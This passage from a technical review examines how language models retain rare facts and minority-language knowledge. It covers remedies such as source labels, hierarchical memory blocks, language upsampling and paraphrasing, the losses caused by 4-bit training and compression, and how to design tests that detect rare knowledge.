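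Adding the compact lines multiplies the frequency of everything they leave out by 1/(1 + τ). At τ = 0.3, the biographies' details about a person's beliefs, friendships or quarrels appear 23% less often. The remedy suits facts that fit into a table, and whoever designs the format decides which facts it includes.

### Source labels and separate memories

Developers can also label text by source, without discarding or rewriting any of it. Allen-Zhu and Li found that after 100 exposures to each useful biography, models trained with junk in the data stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as models trained without it. Putting a label before each useful biography raised this to half. After 300 exposures, models trained with both junk and labels stored as much useful knowledge as models trained without junk had stored after 100. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest putting a site's domain name, such as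 wikipedia.org, before every page from it. Developers wouldn't have to decide which sites matter, since the model could learn during training which labels come before text worth storing.

This may not work for a source whose facts each appear only once. In the experiment, each useful person appeared at least 100 times and most of the junk people never appeared, so the label marked text whose facts would be repeated. A small archive could also be labelled, but memorising one of its documents would not help the model predict the next.

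A more radical approach gives rare knowledge its own parameters, so that common text cannot overwrite it. At Apple, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, built such a system. It works as follows:

1. A program sorts 3.2 billion training documents into 16 groups by similarity of content. It splits each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeats this until there are four levels.
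2. Groups have their own blocks of parameters, in addition to the parameters that all documents share.
3. When a document on chemistry comes up in training, the program fetches the blocks for its groups. Training then changes only those blocks and the shared parameters.
4. When a user asks a question, the program fetches the blocks that best match its wording.

A block at the third level, which has 4,096 groups, is used for only about one document in 4,096, and those documents cover similar topics. Unrelated text therefore interferes much less with the facts stored there.

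Pouransari and colleagues asked models for the atomic numbers of chemical elements. A model with 1.4 billion parameters got 17% right for the fifth of elements mentioned least in its training text. Adding a memory of 21 billion parameters, of which the model used only 153 million at a time, raised this to 83%. In a similar test of a smaller model, blocking the best-matching sixteenth of the memory cut accuracy on all elements from 70% to 20%, so the knowledge was largely stored in the part of the memory designed to hold it.

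The improvement on broader tests was smaller. On a group of benchmarks that require specific knowledge, the 1.4-billion-parameter model averaged 49.7% before the researchers added the memory and trained it further, and 54.9% afterwards. Part of this gain came from the extra training and parameters, because the model averaged 51.3% with a block of the same size that did not depend on the topic.

The memory also did better than a simple form of retrieval. In a slightly different version of these tests, the model averaged 46.9% by itself, 49.2% with passages from Wikipedia and 52.4% with the memory. The comparison puts retrieval at a disadvantage because the search method was basic and the models had not been post-trained to use documents. A smaller model did better with both the memory and retrieval than with either one alone.

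These tests provide little evidence about facts that appear on only a handful of pages. The tested models had no blocks at the fourth level, so even their most specialised blocks each covered about 780,000 documents on average. Any periodic table also gives the atomic numbers of even obscure elements. Pouransari and colleagues suggest that multilingual models could benefit, but did not test any.

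### Giving small languages a larger share

Developers of multilingual models face the same competition between common and rare text. If a model reads languages in proportion to the available text, it hardly sees the small ones. The usual remedy draws text from language i with probability

p_i = n_i^α / Σ_j n_j^α

where n_i is the amount of text in that language and the sum runs over all the languages. An exponent of α = 1 keeps the natural proportions and α = 0 gives every language an equal share. (This α has nothing to do with the one in the formula for critical share.)

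Take three languages with 1,000, 10 and 1 units of text. At α = 0.3, the powers are 7.94, 2.00 and 1.00, which add up to 10.94. Dividing each by this sum gives shares of 73%, 18% and 9%. The last column of the table shows how often the model reads all the text in the smallest language for each time it reads all the text in the largest:

| α | Largest | Middle | Smallest | Passes through the smallest |
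|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0.7 | 95.4% | 3.8% | 0.8% | 8 |
| 0.3 | 73% | 18% | 9% | 126 |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1,000 |

At α = 0.3, the model trains on the smallest language about 92 times as often as under proportional sampling, while the largest loses about a quarter of its share. But the model trains on the same few pages in the smallest language 126 times. Upsampling makes everything in that language more frequent by the same factor, so its rare facts remain rare relative to its common ones, and it can't add facts that the pages don't contain.

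Further repetition eventually stops helping. In Mousavi and colleagues' longest run, recall collapsed after a few passes. Repetition is more useful when the wording varies. Allen-Zhu and Li report that models trained on biographies with only one wording can complete the original sentences but can answer almost no questions about the people, even after further training on questions. With varied wording, the same further training lets models use most of the stored knowledge to answer questions.

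Neither result sets a limit for small languages. A model that is still learning a language's grammar and spelling may gain from more passes than one that is only learning facts, and a corpus that states common facts in several different ways can be repeated more times than one that states each fact once. Developers can cap the number of passes to be safe, but this removes most of the extra exposure for small languages. If the model in the example reads the largest language once and the other two at most ten times, the smallest makes up 0.9% of the text it reads instead of 9%.

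### What generated text can add

If repeating pages stops helping, a developer can have a language model rewrite them. Gu and colleagues used ten paraphrases of each Wikipedia biography for this purpose. Rewriting seems most useful for facts that a corpus states clearly but in only one way, because recall depends on varied wording.

Rewriting text with a language model can also add details that are not in the source. Allen-Zhu and Li had LLaMA-2 write 40 different biographies of each invented person. Models trained on these texts stored slightly less of the intended knowledge per parameter than models trained on simple sentences. The researchers attribute this to irrelevant details that LLaMA-2 added, usually different ones each time, which used up capacity. Every added detail was made up, since the people did not exist. If the rewriting added made-up details about a real but obscure person,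 a later model might store them as facts, and few other documents would contradict them.

Even faithful rewriting only repeats existing testimony. Suppose 30 pages follow a government's account of a massacre and three record what survivors said. Ten versions of each survivor's page would make the two accounts equally frequent, and the ElephantBench results suggest that a model might then mention the survivors' account more often. But any mistake in a survivor's statement would appear ten times, and whatever the survivors left out would still be missing. New interviews or newly digitised letters could fill such gaps. If the rewritten pages reach the open web, they also add to the generated text that can cause model collapse.

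### Minority perspectives remain largely untested

The remedies in this section have mostly been tested on names, dates and numbers. Perspectives are harder to reweight because someone must judge which texts express them, which also makes them hard to count. The native speakers in Deas and colleagues' study agreed fairly well on whether a text was by a native speaker, but they agreed little on whether it was appropriate for a model to produce, and no more than expected by chance on whether it reinforced stereotypes.

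Training on more text in a dialect could help a model understand people who speak it, but they may not want the model to write like them. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in the English associated with white Americans. They also warn that collecting more of a community's writing without its consent can put people's privacy at risk.

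Dodge et al., Gururangan et al., Deas et al. and Stranisci et al. measured what filters remove or score poorly, but none of them trained models with and without the affected text to see whether the models' knowledge or opinions changed. The closest evidence is Waight et al.'s experiment with scripted Chinese news, which shows that added text can change the views a model expresses, though that text came from a powerful state rather than a minority.

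To test the effect of filtering directly, researchers could take two copies of a filtered corpus and restore the removed pages to one of them, in place of unrelated pages of the same length. They could then train a model on each copy and compare which facts and views the two models can express. They would need to make this comparison both before and after post-training, because post-training can hide what the restored pages added.

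## Tests designed to find rare knowledge

The usual measures, average loss and standard benchmark scores, mostly reflect common material, so a model can lose much of its rare knowledge while both barely change. Researchers need a test that can detect rare facts to find out whether a change to the training text restored any of them.

### Learning facts with 4-bit arithmetic

Lu and Zhang's *What the Loss Curve Misses*, for example, compares 16-bit training with training in Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4. A 16-bit number has up to 65,536 possible values and a 4-bit number has at most 16, so 4-bit training rounds numbers much more coarsely before multiplying them.

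The researchers invented people with six details each, such as a birth date and an employer, and divided them into nine equal groups. Each person in the first group appeared once in the training text, and the number of appearances doubled with each group, up to 256. They trained one model with 16-bit multiplications and one with 4-bit multiplications, and repeated this from six random starting points. In other runs, they scattered biographies of 20,000 people among educational web pages.

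After training, they measured how many exposures each model needed to reach the same level of recall. If one model needs 10 exposures to recall half of the facts and another needs 13, the second needs 1.3 times as many. The researchers averaged this ratio over recall levels from 20% to 80%:

| 4-bit training compared with 16-bit | Biographies only | Mixed with web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in validation loss | 0.5% | 2% |
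| Exposures needed, after equal training | 1.32 times | 1.52 times |
| The same, with both models tested in 16 bits | 1.26 times | 1.30 times |
| Exposures needed, at equal validation loss | 1.25 times | 1.22 times |
| The same, with both models tested in 16 bits | 1.21 times | 1.11 times |

Testing in 16 bits showed that part of the deficit came from rounding during the test rather than from missing knowledge. On web pages, the 95% confidence interval for the final figure of 1.11 runs from 0.97 to 1.26. Because this range includes 1, models with equal validation loss (the average loss on text held out for checking) may have learned the facts equally well there. The evidence that 4-bit training slows the learning of facts is stronger than the evidence that validation loss on web text doesn't reflect this slowdown.

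The largest model had 97 million parameters, and no run used more than a billion tokens. The researchers also emulated 4-bit multiplication by rounding the numbers and then multiplying them at higher precision. It is unknown how much worse large models would do on real 4-bit hardware.

### What the average leaves out

The nine groups contain equal numbers of people but take up very different amounts of text:

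| Times each person appears | Share of people | Share of the text that states facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 44% | 3% |
| 16 to 64 | 33% | 22% |
| 128 | 11% | 25% |
| 256 | 11% | 50% |

In the runs with only biographies, 4-bit training raised the loss by about 1.0 to 1.2 bits per fact-stating token for people seen one to four times, and by at most 0.1 bits for those seen 32 times or more. The average increase is 0.46 bits if every fact counts equally, but only 0.06 bits if facts count in proportion to their frequency, as they do in the validation text. Including the stock phrases that every biography repeats lowers the average further.

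The validation text for the web runs mentioned none of the invented people, so it could not directly measure whether the models had learned about them.

### How rounding slows learning

Training changes each parameter based on a number called the gradient. Rounding adds random errors to the gradient, which can slow learning even if they cancel out on average. The standard training method, Adam, divides each change by a running estimate of how large that parameter's gradients usually are. The errors make the gradients look larger, so Adam takes smaller steps. They also add random movement to each step, which obscures what the model should learn from the text.

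For the smaller steps alone, Lu and Zhang estimate the effect as

exposures needed = √(1 + s²/v) times as many

where v is the average squared gradient and s² the average squared error. If the two are equal, the model needs about 1.41 times as many exposures.

A test of this explanation added random noise to the gradients of a model trained in 16 bits. Noise of the same size and pattern as the rounding errors raised the number of exposures needed by 11%, close to the 13% increase from rounding only the gradient calculations. That rounding changed the validation loss by only 0.1%. With twice as much noise, random movement accounted for about two-thirds of the extra exposures and did not fade during training. Taking larger steps did not help. Full 4-bit training also produces errors that do not cancel out, so this mechanism explains only part of the extra exposures it requires.

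Judging a remedy by loss can also overstate how well it works. An adapted version of Nvidia's training recipe shrank the loss gap by 60% but reduced the extra exposures needed to learn facts by only 42%. Training the last fifth of the run in 16-bit precision did not restore rare facts that the model had seen only before the switch.

### Compression after training

Developers often round the numbers in a finished model to make it cheaper to run. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) rounded the intermediate numbers that four models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters calculate as they read. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average loss in bits. At the best settings, perplexity rose by 6% to 16%, while accuracy on closed-book questions fell by 10% to 23%.

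Those percentages are on different scales, so the kinds of questions the models could no longer answer are better evidence. The researchers roughly estimated how widely known each fact was by counting how many of the other three models could answer the question before compression. Models generally lost 43% to 51% of the answers that no other model could give, but only 6% to 9% of those that all the others could give. For the weakest model, Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 43% and 19%. A similar difference remained among answers the models had given with equal confidence.

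Perplexity is still useful for choosing between compression settings. In 33 of 34 comparisons, the setting that raised perplexity more also lost more answers.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, reached a more favorable view of compression after rounding the parameters of three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and finding modest losses overall. The 8-bit versions recalled facts about as well as the originals, while the 4-bit versions did worse. Losses tended to be greater for kinds of facts that the original model had not fully learned, so losses among rare facts could still be heavier than the average.

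A single score for stored knowledge can also exaggerate how much a model has forgotten. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained models in which most parameters could take only three values. At 25 million parameters, these models stored 9% as many bits about invented people as 16-bit models did, although their perplexity was only 1.58 times as high. The score was so low partly because many of the models collapsed late in training. Their loss rose sharply on birth months, which they had never learned to predict, but their other predictions were unchanged. A different training schedule avoided most of the damage and raised the score to about a quarter of the 16-bit models' score.

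Compression can also reduce how much text a model can recite word for word. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing some attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier words, reduced the number of passages the model could recite. Its score on the benchmark used to choose the heads stayed about the same or improved. In *Bits and Memories* (2026), though, a model with a billion parameters kept about 95% of its general ability at 4 bits and could still recite over 70% of its memorised passages. Neither result directly measures knowledge of rare facts, since a model can recite a passage without being able to answer questions about it.

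### What benchmark averages hide

MMLU, a widely used set of English exam questions in 57 subjects, has the same problem as average loss. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 professional and volunteer annotators review 2,850 of its questions, 50 from each subject. The annotators judged that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Among the questions whose answers depended on one culture, 86.5% depended on a Western culture, 1.1% on an African culture and 0.7% on an Indigenous culture.

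By these figures, only two or three of the 2,850 questions depended on Indigenous culture. A model that got them all wrong would score about a tenth of a percentage point lower. Translating the test into other languages does not change the topics it covers.

*Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday knowledge in more than 100 languages, shows that average scores can obscure large differences between languages. Some models averaged over 90% across languages, but on a set of translated questions, the best commercial model scored 68 percentage points lower in its worst language than in its best. Its score in the worst language was therefore at most 32%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options.

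### Designing a better test

Researchers testing for rare knowledge should report results separately for facts of different frequency and explain how they measured frequency. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) partly meets this standard. It has 500 questions about local topics in each of 31 languages, split into halves by how often people visited the source Wikipedia pages. Models averaged 24% on questions from the more visited pages and 21% on the rest. But every page was among the 6,000 most visited in its language, so even the less visited half contains few truly obscure subjects.

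People from a community should write the questions about it, because outsiders may not know what is worth asking. For some languages, replacing the local questions in MultiLoKo with translated English ones changed a model's score by more than 20 points, though the models' overall ranking stayed the same. A developer could therefore use translated questions to choose a model, but might try to improve the wrong languages based on the scores.

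Language models are a poor substitute for people when writing local questions. Most *Global PIQA* contributors wrote their questions by hand. Two groups that started with model-generated questions kept only 14.6% and 22% of them, and the Tamil group found such questions "consistently inadequate". But local questions can differ in difficulty between languages. Models did unusually well in Tagalog on MultiLoKo, perhaps because the Tagalog questions were simpler. *Global PIQA* addresses this by also including a set of questions translated into nearly all its languages.

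Scoring should distinguish false answers from missing ones, as ElephantBench does when it separates partial from failed recall. Calderon and colleagues had their grader label answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect, with a fourth label for those that were unattempted or impossible to check. MultiLoKo accepts only answers that match the expected wording, and one Qwen model's score on it fell from 19.7% to 2.5% after the model became an assistant. Hupkes and Bogoychev found that assistants often ignored the required answer format, so this drop may be weak evidence of what the model knew.

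Each frequency band also needs enough questions. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its score on 100 questions will usually fall within about 8 points of that. If those questions are split into five bands of 20, the margin for each band grows to about 18 points, which is too wide to detect most improvements.

These tests take a lot of work to create. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries volunteered for *Global PIQA*, and one group spent a month adapting sentences spoken by family and friends. For MultiLoKo, paid writers wrote 15,500 questions, other people reviewed them, and two more answered each one as a check. Tests with invented people take far less work, and Lu and Zhang ran all of theirs on a single consumer graphics card. But such tests measure how well a training method teaches rare facts, not whether a corpus contains the facts a community cares about.

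### From measurement to repair

None of these studies describes developers measuring a gap in a model's knowledge of a community, changing the pretraining corpus in response, and then finding a smaller gap. The closest examples are experiments like Gu and colleagues', who changed a training mixture so that small models learned facts about more people. They did not start from a gap that a community had identified in a widely used model.

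Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers usually correct unwanted behaviour after training instead of finding out how training produced it. For example, when OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", the company added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. This made the pictures more varied but left the model unchanged. Biderman, Khan and colleagues recommend monitoring models during training, when developers could still rebalance the data.

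A developer cannot tell from a low score alone what to repair, because the model may have stored the facts but be unable to recall them. Adding documents makes most sense when the model also fails the encoding test.

### Training to the test

Developers may raise a model's test score without teaching it much beyond the test. Suppose an archive contains 10,000 facts, a model knows 30% of them, and a test asks about 200. Adding text about those 200 could raise the score from 30% to 100%, although the model would still know only 31.4% of the archive. A second set of 200 questions, chosen at random and kept secret, would reveal this.

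MultiLoKo keeps half of its questions private, and developers must submit a model to get a score on them. The licence for Global PIQA forbids training on its questions, but this protects the test only if developers comply and keep copies out of their training data.

Developers can still train to a test with secret questions by training more heavily on the source of those questions. Hupkes and Bogoychev acknowledge that training much more on Wikipedia in many languages could raise a model's MultiLoKo score. The model would learn real facts, and its score on the secret half would probably rise too, since those questions also come from Wikipedia. But it might learn nothing more about local knowledge that Wikipedia leaves out. Detecting that would require some secret questions from other sources, such as local newspapers, community archives or interviews.
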